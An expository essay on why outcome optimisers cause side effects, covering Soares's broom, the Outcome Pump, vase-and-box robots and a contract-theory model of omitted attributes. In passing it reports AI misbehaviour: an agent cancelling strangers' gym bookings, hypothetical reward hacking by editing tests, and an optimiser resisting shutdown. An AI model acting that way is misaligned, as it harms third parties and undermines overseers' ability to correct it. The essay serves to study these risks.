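# Side effects of unbounded optimisation: why an outcome-optimiser ignores constraints a human would take for granted

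## The argument and where it came from

An AI system that pursues a goal can damage things that aren't part of the goal. AI safety researchers call this damage a side effect, and they have an argument for expecting a lot of it. People who ask for something take many conditions for granted and state almost none of them. A system that ranks its options purely by the stated goal gives the unstated conditions no weight, so it will violate them whenever that improves the result even slightly. Proponents of the argument expect the damage to grow as such systems become more capable, and some think it could end in catastrophe. Versions of the argument go back at least to 1960.

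### A broom with a scoring rule

The usual illustration comes from the 1940 Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse, as a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and then cannot make it stop. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rewrote the scene as a computer program in a talk at Google. In the transcript, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, published in April 2017, Mickey starts by writing down a score:

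$$U_{\text{broom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

The program looks through actions available to the broom, estimates each one's expected score, and outputs one with a high estimate. Soares calls this last step "sorta-argmax". In mathematics, argmax returns the input that gives a function its highest value, but a real program can't check every action in the time available and only needs to find a good one.

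The score is the broom's *stated objective*, the function or instruction the system actually has to optimise. An *outcome optimiser* is a system that compares the expected results of its options and takes the one that scores highest on a given objective. *Expected value* is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, so a plan that fills the cauldron nine times in ten has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

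Mickey's own preferences, if he could write them all down, would look more like this:

$$U_{\text{human}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \\ -10 & \text{if the workshop floods} \\ +0.2 & \text{if it's funny} \\ -1{,}000{,}000 & \text{if someone dies} \\ \dots & \text{and a whole lot more} \end{cases}$$

Every line that applies adds to the total. Some invented probabilities show the effect of the lines missing from the broom's score. Suppose the broom can stop when the cauldron looks full, which gives a 99% chance that it is full and keeps the floor dry. If it keeps pouring, that chance rises to 99.9%, but the workshop is certain to flood and there is a one in ten thousand chance that someone drowns. By the broom's score, stopping is worth 0.99 and continuing is worth 0.999, so the program keeps pouring. By the human score, stopping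 is still worth 0.99, but continuing is worth 0.999 − 10 − (0.0001 × 1,000,000) = −109.001, or −108.801 with the 0.2 points for comedy. The program gains 0.009 points on its own score and loses about 110 on the human one. The flood and the drowning are *side effects*, meaning changes to the world that are neither part of the stated objective nor counted in its score.

Soares adapted the example from a talk that Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, gave at Stanford in May 2016. In the transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky points out that the broom's score would do little harm if "full" and "empty" were the only two results the broom could bring about, because the broom's score and the human one are both highest at "full". Problems arise when the broom can also do things Mickey didn't have in mind, such as emptying another bucket into a cauldron that is already full, because the two scores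 differ on those options.

### Three senses of "unbounded"

People who write about unbounded optimisation can mean quite different things by the word, and the cauldron example has only some of them.

Some objectives have no maximum score. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is one, since each additional paperclip raises the total. Mickey's objective, by contrast, has a maximum score of 1, and the broom gets no points for individual buckets. Soares stresses this because the objective looks so modest as written.

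Sometimes the *means* have no limit. Mickey's program doesn't restrict how much water, time or floor space the job may use. Mickey wanted the system to "not try too hard", as Soares puts it, but the program contains no such instruction. Because it maximises expected score, a little more certainty is always worth some points, and the program has no better use for spare resources than increasing that certainty. *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares's slides for a version of the talk, contrasts this with a "task", meaning a goal with bounds on space, time, fulfillability and effort. Fulfillability is roughly the ceiling on the score, and it is the only one of these bounds that Mickey set.

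Sometimes the search also has no limit. *Search strength* is how many options a system considers and how reliably it finds the highest-scoring one. Soares imagines an extreme case, a box that takes a description of any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the output extremely large. He says he would not know how to use such a box to develop a new technology without causing a catastrophe.

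The argument depends mostly on the optimiser having unlimited means. Capping the score does not block it, as the broom example shows. The search also need not be as powerful as the magic box. It only has to reach options that the person asking did not picture, and even a weak search can sometimes do that. Soares mentions an experiment in which the researchers Bird and Layzell used a simple genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. The winning design turned the circuit tracks on the motherboard into a radio and replayed an oscillating signal from the test equipment, without using the capacitor on the chip. The circuit harmed nobody, but a very weak search had found a solution its designers had not considered.

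### The argument, premise by premise

1. A request leaves most of its conditions unsaid. The person making it assumes that all sorts of things will stay acceptable, and does not mention them. These are the *background conditions*.
2. An outcome optimiser weighs only what its stated objective counts. Anything else that people care about is an *omitted variable*, and it makes no difference to the choice between options unless it happens to affect the score.
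3. Options that raise the score often disturb omitted variables, because something links the two, such as a resource that both depend on. Such a link is a *coupling*.
4. Stronger search finds more options of this kind.
5. Therefore, the more capable the optimiser, the more damage we should expect.

The claim about requests is hard to dispute. The claim that an outcome optimiser weighs only its stated objective is close to a definition, so a critic who rejects it for a particular AI system is denying that the system is an outcome optimiser. The critic may well be right about some systems, but only evidence about how they behave can settle it.

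The argument has a weak spot that I think is underrated and that is easy to miss in the broom story. A stronger search finds more destructive options, but it also finds more tidy ones: a cleverer broom might fit a lid, or run a hose with a shut-off valve. The damage grows only if destructive options are disproportionately common among the *highest-scoring* ones, not just more numerous overall. If the best way to fill a cauldron were also the cleanest, an outcome optimiser would behave well by luck. The conclusion therefore depends on how tightly the score is coupled to everything else, and in which direction.

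### Neither malice nor misunderstanding

These premises do not require the system to be hostile. Soares calls the idea of a program breaking free of its source code "just confused", and in his telling the broom carries out its code too effectively rather than rebelling against it. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says that artificial agents would not automatically acquire either a lust for power or a human sense of fairness or compassion.

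Soares grants that a really intelligent broom in the cauldron story might know what Mickey meant, but argues that this knowledge would not by itself change what the broom does. He distinguishes the system's model of the world, which predicts what will happen, from its objective, which scores the predictions. The broom's model may accurately predict Mickey's horror at the flood, but this prediction affects the broom's choice only if the objective has a term for his horror or if a horrified Mickey would get in the way.

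He adds an asymmetry that I find more persuasive than the distinction. If the system's model is wrong, its plans fail and its score drops, so it has an incentive to correct the error. Until it does, the error limits what it can do. An error in the objective does not lower the score, so the system has no incentive to correct it and remains just as capable.

The argument applies most clearly to a system like the broom, where a programmer writes the objective as a separate piece of code. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary English has to interpret them before it has an objective to pursue, so its understanding at least partly determines what that objective is.

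### From Wiener to the present

Long before Soares, the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He paired it with "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Magic in such tales is literal-minded, he wrote, and he expected the same trouble from machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games, whose rules for victory differ from a country's real interests, might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener therefore advised making certain, before starting such a machine, that the purpose we give it is the one "which we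 really desire".

Wiener drew on fairy tales, but also on draughts-playing programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. His warning was about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the information to step in, a condition that later versions tend to drop. If the machines were slower, the factory owner would notice the bottles in time. Soares's argument does not need this condition. He expects a capable enough optimiser, such as a broom set to fill cauldrons, to resist being switched off because it would then achieve less of its goal.

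In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) considered a case with higher stakes, that of a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. His paperclip maker appears twice in the paper, for different purposes that people often conflate. He first uses it to show that an artificial mind could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can. He later uses it to describe an accident, in which a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system and the resulting superintelligence starts turning the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom also suggested a possible solution that others have since pursued, which is to have the superintelligence help work out what we really intended by a request.

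In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued against the hope, left open by Wiener's advice, that stating the purpose carefully enough would be enough to make it safe. He imagined a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies, argued that each patch to a wish leaves other disasters possible, and concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014) put the genie stories in mathematical form, claiming that an optimiser will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values.

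Up to this point, the argument was about machines that nobody had built. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley applied it to robots doing everyday tasks. They wrote that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to imprecise speculation. The first of their five research problems is "negative side effects", which they illustrate with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

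A designer who foresees that an agent might break a vase can add a penalty for breaking it. But the agent could also damage many other things in the room, such as electrical sockets and walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. The designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

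They also give a reason to think that side effects will be bad on average, which is only an assumption in the broom story. The present state of an environment may already reflect what people want (someone put the vase there on purpose), so disturbing it is more likely to make things worse than better. This is plausible for offices, but less obviously true of places that nobody has arranged to suit themselves. Because knocking over furniture is bad in nearly every task, they thought it worth looking for a general solution that could carry over between tasks.

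*Concrete Problems* separates side effects from "reward hacking", where the system games the score without doing what the designer intended. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase while cleaning the floor has caused a side effect, while one that disables its own vision so that it sees no mess has hacked its reward. Later writers do not always separate the two. In their September 2026 essay *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant, and it covers both. One of their hypothetical agents cuts a company's costs by cancelling an essential emergency service, which is a side effect. Another makes software pass its tests by editing the tests, which is reward hacking.

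The real cases are more telling than the hypothetical ones. In one, an AI agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Because the room had a fixed number of places, giving the user one meant taking it from somebody else.

Schneier and Raghavan attribute such behaviour to a missing skill, writing that AI cannot yet grasp the vast unstated context that makes a request sensible. Yudkowsky would explain it differently. In a note added to his 2007 essay in May 2024, he protested that he had never claimed a superintelligence would fail to understand human values; his point was about what one would have to get it to *want*. If agents do damage because they misread requests, agents that understand requests better will do less, and premise 5 has the trend backwards. But greater capability makes the damage worse if agents read the request correctly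 and optimise something narrower anyway. Schneier and Raghavan's account of the gym booking is consistent with either explanation.

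## What a request leaves unsaid

The gym agent's user wanted a place in a full class. "I want a place in the class" can mean that having a place is better than not having one if everything else stays the same, or that any outcome with a place is better than any outcome without one, whatever else happens. People who say such things nearly always mean the first, but a program that scores outcomes only by whether the user has a place acts on the second. It therefore counts cancelling a stranger's booking to get the place as a success.

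### Goals with everything else held fixed

The modest reading is called *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made the idea central to his logic of preference in 1963. AI researchers came to it through planning programs, which look for a sequence of actions that ends in a state meeting some condition, the goal. Such a program sorts states into those that meet the condition and those that don't. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, asked what such a goal implies about preferences and argued that the sweeping reading can't be right.

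Their counterexample is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The outcomes in which it has them differ in how long it took to get them, how good the bananas are, whether the monkey slips on a peel, and even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse than many without. A monkey that considered only bananas would choose badly, but an analyst who treated the goal as its only preference would find nothing irrational in its choices.

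Wellman and Doyle's definition splits each outcome into two parts, the goal condition $\gamma$ (met or not met) and the residual $r$, which is everything else about the outcome. Writing $\succsim$ for "at least as good as", $\gamma$ is a goal if

$$(\gamma, r) \succsim (\neg\gamma, r) \quad \text{for every } r$$

for which both outcomes are possible. It is a strict goal if the first outcome is actually better for at least one $r$. The same $r$ appears on both sides, and that is the ceteris paribus condition. The sweeping reading would put $r$ on one side and an unrelated $r'$ on the other, so that bananas with a broken leg would beat no bananas and good health.

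Actions rarely leave the residual unchanged. Wellman and Doyle note that achieving a goal may not make things better overall, because whatever brings about $\gamma$ may also change $r$. They take this framework from multiattribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory that deals with choices that involve several kinds of value, and they don't cite von Wright.

Some sensible wants fail even the modest definition. Wearing a raincoat is better than not wearing one in the rain and worse in the sunshine, so "I am wearing a raincoat" is not a goal once rain counts as part of the residual. We can fix this by adding the condition "if it is raining" or by stating the deeper want, which is to stay dry. Everyday requests often depend on unstated conditions too. For example, someone who asks a housemate to leave the heating on is assuming that it is winter.

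### Four outcomes and a vase

In the earlier example of a robot that has to move a box past a vase, two features matter: whether the robot moves the box and whether the vase stays intact. They give four possible outcomes, which form six pairs. The middle column below shows which preferences between the paired outcomes follow from "I want the box moved" when it is read ceteris paribus. The last column shows how each pair is ranked by a score of 1 for a moved box and 0 otherwise.

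| First outcome | Second outcome | Other things being equal | Score of 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved, intact | Not moved, intact | First is better | First is better |
| Moved, broken | Not moved, broken | First is better | First is better |
| Moved, intact | Moved, broken | Open | Equal |
| Not moved, intact | Not moved, broken | Open | Equal |
| Moved, intact | Not moved, broken | Open | First is better |
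| Moved, broken | Not moved, intact | Open | First is better |

The request settles two of the six comparisons. An outcome optimiser can't leave the other four open as the person did, because it scores each outcome with a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Where two outcomes differ only in the vase, it scores them equally. The last row is worse, because moving the box and breaking the vase scores higher than leaving everything alone, and the person who asked may well disagree.

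The robot's indifference to the vase does more harm because its two routes are seldom equally good. Suppose that going round the vase delivers the box 98% of the time, and going straight through delivers it 99% of the time but always breaks the vase. If a moved box is worth 1 and the vase is worth $v$, going straight through is worth $0.99 - v$, which is more than 0.98 only if $v$ is below 0.01. The optimiser goes straight through because it acts as though $v$ were zero, but that choice suits only an owner who values one moved box more than a hundred vases.

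Adding "the vase is intact" as a second goal settles five of the six comparisons and leaves open only the last row, the trade of a vase for a moved box. But goals settle a smaller share of comparisons as the number of features grows. With $n$ yes-or-no features, a single goal settles one comparison in every $2^n - 1$, which is one in three for two features and one in 1,023 for ten. Stating all ten features as goals still settles only 58,025 of the 523,776 comparisons, or about 11%. In the rest, each outcome meets a goal that the other misses. For that reason, Wellman and Doyle say that goals alone can't always determine a unique choice, and that a designer who wants one must also specify how much each goal counts and how the goals interact.

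### The Outcome Pump

The device in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the Outcome Pump, contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its user can also set a reset probability $r(o)$ for each possible outcome $o$. If $P(o)$ is the ordinary probability of the outcome, the probability with the Pump running is

$$P'(o) \propto P(o)\,(1 - r(o))$$

If the reset probability is 99% when a fair coin lands heads and 1% when it lands tails, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

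The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his mother is inside. The Pump can't process English, so he holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders, lets the pattern-matching software extend the match to her whole body, and sets the reset probability to fall as her distance from the centre of the building increases. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body through the air at high speed, away from the centre.

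An example with invented figures shows how the Pump can reach such an unlikely event. Suppose that without the Pump, the chance of rescue by a passer-by is one in ten and the chance of an explosion is one in ten thousand, so rescue is a thousand times more likely. If the user's settings keep one in a million rescues but one in a hundred explosions, the weights become 0.1 × 0.000001 for rescue and 0.0001 × 0.01 for the explosion, which makes the explosion ten times more likely than rescue.

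The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, which is supposed to cover whatever a wish leaves out. The Pump is almost certain to reset any future in which the user presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him. The setting made pressing the button improbable, and a future in which he dies before he can press it satisfies that setting.

Suppose instead that he adds a condition to the wish in advance, to rule out futures that scatter the building's materials over too large a volume. His mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. A longer wish might also rule out futures in which the walls crumble, or in which a rescue worker carries out her body after the fire. Each condition removes one way of fulfilling the wish but doesn't change how the others are ranked.

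Yudkowsky argues that the user foresees his mother's death, doesn't want it, and forbids the particular event that leads to it. The general concern stays in his head while the wish grows into a giant table of separate verdicts. Asking for her to be alive would state the concern itself, but it would leave out that he also wants her healthy and not traumatised by the way she is rescued. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though it would be better, "ceteris paribus" in Yudkowsky's words, to spare it. The dog, like the vase, is something he would want spared but might not think to mention. A list of goals also doesn't settle harder trades, such as her life against a convicted murderer's, or against every surviving copy of a Bach fugue.

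### How long a safe wish has to be

A stated objective does no harm if the option that scores highest on it is acceptable, even if it ranks all the other options wrongly. Many tasks meet this condition. For example, a chess program whose only options are legal moves can't break a vase. Yudkowsky's conclusion that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality is false for these tasks if taken literally. But his essay allows for such cases, since he separates genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" from those for which no wish is safe.

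Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) also concede, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, that penalising each foreseeable kind of disruption can be enough for an agent that works in a narrow set of environments, although it often takes a lot of human input and is unlikely to scale to more complex ones. An optimiser also doesn't need all 523,776 comparisons from the ten-feature case if some available option meets all ten goals, because that option beats or ties with every other and no trade-off arises. A robot that has room to walk round the vase, and would gain only a little speed by going straight, may need just one extra line in its instructions, but if the vase blocks the corridor, the robot needs to know what the vase is worth.

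Even a request for a small task can have harmful side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that came to light only after the machines went on sale in Asia. The risk depends on how many things the machine's available actions can affect, and a home contains more of these than the vacuum's designers have in mind. The damage in both cases was small because a vacuum cleaner can't do much.

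Short catch-all clauses can forbid too much. "Cause nothing irreversible" would protect the vase, but Krakovna and colleagues observe that it would also forbid making an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible.

The outcome in the Outcome Pump story also depends a good deal on the quantity the user entered. Distance has no upper limit, so a future that puts the woman's body in orbit scores higher than one that leaves her safe on the pavement. If he had entered a yes-or-no condition, such as "outside, alive and unhurt within ten minutes", with a reset guaranteed for every other outcome, the formula would not have changed the relative odds of the futures that met it. If a neighbour carrying her out was a thousand times likelier than a freak blast that set her down unharmed, it would still be a thousand times likelier. The dog would fare about as well as dogs do in successful rescues.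 That wish is far shorter than a full statement of human morality, and it goes badly wrong only if every ordinary rescue is so improbable that bizarre ones become the likeliest way to meet the condition.

An outcome optimiser with the same yes-or-no condition would look for the plan most likely to meet it, as Mickey's broom does with its cauldron, rather than preserve those odds. So Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong for weak devices, closed environments and systems that settle for an ordinary success, but it is close to right for a strong optimiser whose options can affect most of what people value.

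### Why the harmful plan doesn't occur to people

A stranger who hears "Get my mother out of that building!" may help or may pretend not to have heard, but won't think of blowing up the building. Yudkowsky explains that people don't even consider plans they judge to be extremely bad. The stranger shares enough of the asker's values to reject the explosion before consciously considering it.

Someone trying to write a safe instruction has the same blind spot as the stranger, so the instruction sounds complete to them. Rereading it carefully won't help much, because a decent reader doesn't think of the plans it fails to exclude.

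Yudkowsky gives a real example from biology. Some early biologists claimed that selection in favour of groups with small populations would lead individuals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters enforced such selection in the laboratory, they got cannibalism instead, especially of immature females. In hindsight this makes sense, because under those conditions cannibals leave more offspring than individuals who give up breeding. The biologists had considered only solutions they would have used themselves.

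Shared values explain why a neighbour doesn't demolish the house, but they explain less about people who work for strangers. A removal man may not care at all about a customer's vase, yet he still walks round it.

### Terms that nobody wrote down

Economists and lawyers have studied this kind of gap in contracts for decades. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function a designer gives an AI system with the contract an employer gives a worker. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every state of the world, but in practice people can't write one. They can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time and money, and courts can't enforce terms whose breach they can't verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. Even an order for 100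 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

They then replace the box-moving robot of Amodei and colleagues with a hired worker. Like the robot's reward, her contract pays for each box and doesn't mention vases. When a vase appears in her path, she walks round it, because the written words are only part of her contract. Courts and custom add *implied terms*, unwritten obligations that bind both parties. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job, damage her reputation with employers, or feel ashamed. Implied terms also protect her, since nobody would expect her to finish the job if her employer locked her out.

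Whether a machine should avoid breaking the vase depends on the circumstances, so the missing term can't simply be "don't break vases". In one version of the case described by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, and nobody cares about the vase. In another, the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that knocking it over will anger the gods and hinder their recovery. A person who knows the community can usually tell these situations apart, and can ask a lawyer or a court about the hard ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing the community's norms into a machine would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They propose instead that a machine learn to predict which actions the people around it would judge wrongful, and count such a judgement as a loss.

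For this proposal to work, the system must predict people's judgement accurately and give it a negative weight. Researchers dispute how well language models can already make the prediction. A machine has no ready-made source for the negative weight, because a worker's implied terms constrain only someone who has wages, a reputation or a clear conscience to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that penalties imposed from outside seem hard to transfer to AI, and look to internalised guilt and shame as the model. But an artificial counterpart of shame is another term in the stated objective, and it protects only those things whose loss the system correctly predicts that people would condemn.

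Human workers also stop filling the gaps in a request when the incentive is strong enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an example from economics in which a garage pays its mechanics for completed repairs, which induces them to mislead customers about what needs repairing, even though they live under the same courts and customs as everyone else. Similarly, teachers whose pay depends on test scores neglect skills that the tests don't measure, so the economists Holmström and Milgrom suggested that a fixed salary might be better. Weakening the reward for the measurable part of a job can improve how the rest is done. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, extend the comparison with contracts to a mathematical model in which the stated and unstated goods compete for limited resources.

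### Knowing what changes and caring about it

Discussions of side effects often mention the *frame problem*, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Krakovna and colleagues call the two problems related, and both involve an endless list of things that nobody mentions. But the frame problem is about predicting an action's consequences, so in Soares's distinction it concerns the system's model of the world, not its objective.

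The frame problem was originally a problem in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a program that has two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but for 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that would take nearly 100,000 extra rules.

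The usual remedy is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary, a default called the "common sense law of inertia". Researchers took years to make this work because ordinary logic can't easily express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions (for example, moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

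Philosophers took up the wider question of how a reasoner can tell which consequences are relevant without checking all of them. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should update its record of where the cup is, and where a spoon resting in the cup is, but it needn't reconsider the room temperature. What counts as relevant depends on the job. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while the bare shelf underneath matters if the job is to clean the cupboard. Many philosophers regard this wider problem as unsolved for systems that reason with sentence-like descriptions of the world.

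Solving either version would not protect the vase from a robot whose objective omits it. For most everyday actions, it is a good guess that anything not mentioned stays unchanged. An outcome optimiser instead treats anything its objective doesn't mention as unimportant, which is a bad guess about what people value.

A system can go wrong because it lacks knowledge or because its objective omits something people value, and the two can look the same from the outside. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston whose instructions not to hit obstacles left them stuck behind seagulls standing in the road. The objective was fine, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward scares birds away, which their developers later added. If a car optimises travel time and soaks pedestrians as it speeds through puddles, the fault is in its objective if nothing in it counts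 against splashing people. The South Korean vacuum cleaner mistook hair for dust, so its memorable side effect is poor evidence for the argument about omitted values.

Language models also have trouble predicting the effects of actions. *ProRAC* (2025), a paper on reasoning about actions, reports that models sometimes predict no change in an object's state after an action that should have altered it, or update some affected objects but miss the indirect effects on others. A model that makes such mistakes could cause damage even if it gives full weight to everything its user cares about.

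One way to separate the two faults is to ask whether a correct forecast would change the system's choice. It should change the vacuum cleaner's choice if it is set only to clean up dust, but it would not change the choice of a car scored only on travel time.

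## Why omitted variables get pushed to extremes

A car that optimises only travel time is indifferent to whether pedestrians get splashed. From indifference alone, we would expect it to splash them only when it happened to pass a pedestrian near a puddle. Its side effects would be scattered, some bad, some good and most trivial. To expect serious damage, we need a reason why moving an omitted variable in a particular direction would raise the score.

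The omitted variable can be a resource the system draws down, as other people's bookings were for the gym agent, or an obstacle, like the vase in the robot's path. It can also change as a by-product of something that raises the score, as when the broom wets the floor by topping up the cauldron.

How far an optimiser pushes an omitted variable depends on how the variable is connected to the score. A robot that breaks a vase to clear its path gains nothing by grinding the pieces into powder. If the variable is a resource, the optimiser has reason to keep using it for as long as using more improves the score. A by-product grows with the activity that causes it, so a factory that doubles its output may well double its fumes, even though the fumes don't improve the score.

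### Why Russell wrote "often"

Russell wrote that a system with $n$ variables and an objective that depends on only $k$ of them "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a car told to reach the airport as fast as possible. Its objective includes journey time but not speed, acceleration, traffic rules or the survival of the passengers. If the airport is 30 km away, the trip takes 30 minutes at 60 km/h, 15 minutes at 120 km/h and 10 minutes at 180 km/h. A higher speed always scores better, so the car goes as fast as the engine and the road allow.

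Omitted variables often go to extremes, but not always. A variable goes to the end of its range if the score keeps improving in that direction. If the score is best at some middle value, the system chooses that value, which may still be wrong for people. For example, a program that maximises a greenhouse's tomato crop will choose the temperature that suits tomatoes, even if it is uncomfortable for the gardener. If the variable doesn't affect the score, optimisation doesn't push it in any direction.

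Armstrong also explains why designers may see no sign of the problem beforehand. In ordinary conditions, many omitted variables change together with the stated ones. A person whose heart is beating is usually alive and reasonably healthy, so "keep the heart beating" looks like a decent objective until a system finds ways to keep a heart going in somebody who is neither well nor conscious. Other omitted variables barely change in ordinary conditions. Someone could train the car on thousands of drives to the airport, and none would include a driver killing the passengers. Armstrong expects both kinds of protection to weaken as more extreme optimisation takes the system further from typical conditions.

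Resources are probably the most general of the three routes, because nearly every task can use more energy, space or computing power. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford republished Russell's remark together with his claim that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire resources to succeed at its task. Later theorems about power-seeking are attempts to make that claim precise.

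### A budget that every good draws on

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built their model around the resource route. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility $U(s)$ depends on all $L$ attributes, but the stated objective $\tilde{U}$ covers only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The system has to solve

$$\max_s \; \tilde{U}(s_1, \dots, s_J) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(s) \le 0 \;\text{ and }\; s_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i$$

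Here $C$ is a constraint function that separates possible states from impossible ones, and $b_i$ is the lowest value that attribute $i$ can take. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that $U$ and $C$ are continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, and that $\tilde{U}$ is continuous and strictly increasing in the $J$ attributes it covers. More of any attribute is therefore always better for the person and uses up some of what the world can supply. Their only assumptions about how the system searches are that it changes the state gradually, passes only through possible states, and eventually gets as close as it can to the highest attainable score.

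Their Theorem 1 concerns the case in which the system settles at some final state $s^*$. In that state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum $b_k$. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose that some omitted attribute $k$ is still above its minimum in the final state.
2. Lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Because $C$ is strictly increasing, this frees some of the budget.
3. Spend the freed budget on raising a stated attribute $j$ by a small amount $\delta$.
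4. The new state is possible and has a higher stated score, so the system would not have settled at $s^*$.

Rohin Shah makes the same point without symbols in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. He explains that the system takes whatever resources the omitted attribute was using and applies them elsewhere.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising, and add that the final state may not be bad, because an attribute's minimum can be tolerable. For example, if a law requires a website to carry some local news, the legal minimum may be enough for most readers.

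### Ad revenue against community well-being

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100:

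$$U = A + B + C + D, \qquad A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$$

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer asks the system to optimise only A + B. A site that has shown posts in chronological order until now might start with little revenue and a contented community, say at (1, 1, 7, 7). Suppose the system raises A and B equally, lowers C and D equally, and uses the whole budget throughout. No attribute can go below zero.

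| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Stated score, A + B | Utility, A + B + C + D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective works well for a good while, raising utility from 16 to 20, the most the budget allows. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result in a different model, where an imperfect objective can improve on today's level if the system's capabilities are sufficiently limited.

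The damage occurs between the last two rows. At a stated score of 14, the designer is no worse off than at the start. The system then gains another 0.14 points, about 1% of the maximum score, by taking the last 2 points of diversity and well-being. A designer who watched only the stated score would see it rise throughout, with the smallest gains at the end, where the harm per point gained is greatest.

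Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity they call *sensitivity*, which is how much utility a little more of an attribute adds, divided by how much of the budget it uses. In this example, an attribute at level $s$ has a sensitivity of $1/(2s)$. At the start, sensitivity is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so moving a little of the budget from diversity to revenue adds seven times as much utility as it removes. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 1/10, so there is nothing left to gain and every further move does net harm.

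Choosing a different pair of attributes doesn't help in the end, because with zero as the floor, maximising an equally weighted sum of any two leads to a utility of 14.1. Stating three attributes leads to 17.3, which is below the peak but better than the start. The starting point also matters. If a site starts at (10, 0, 0, 0), having sacrificed everything else to revenue, a system that optimises only A + B raises its utility from 10 to 14.1. The argument for expecting harm is therefore strongest where people have already arranged things fairly well, as Amodei and colleagues assumed about the room with the vase.

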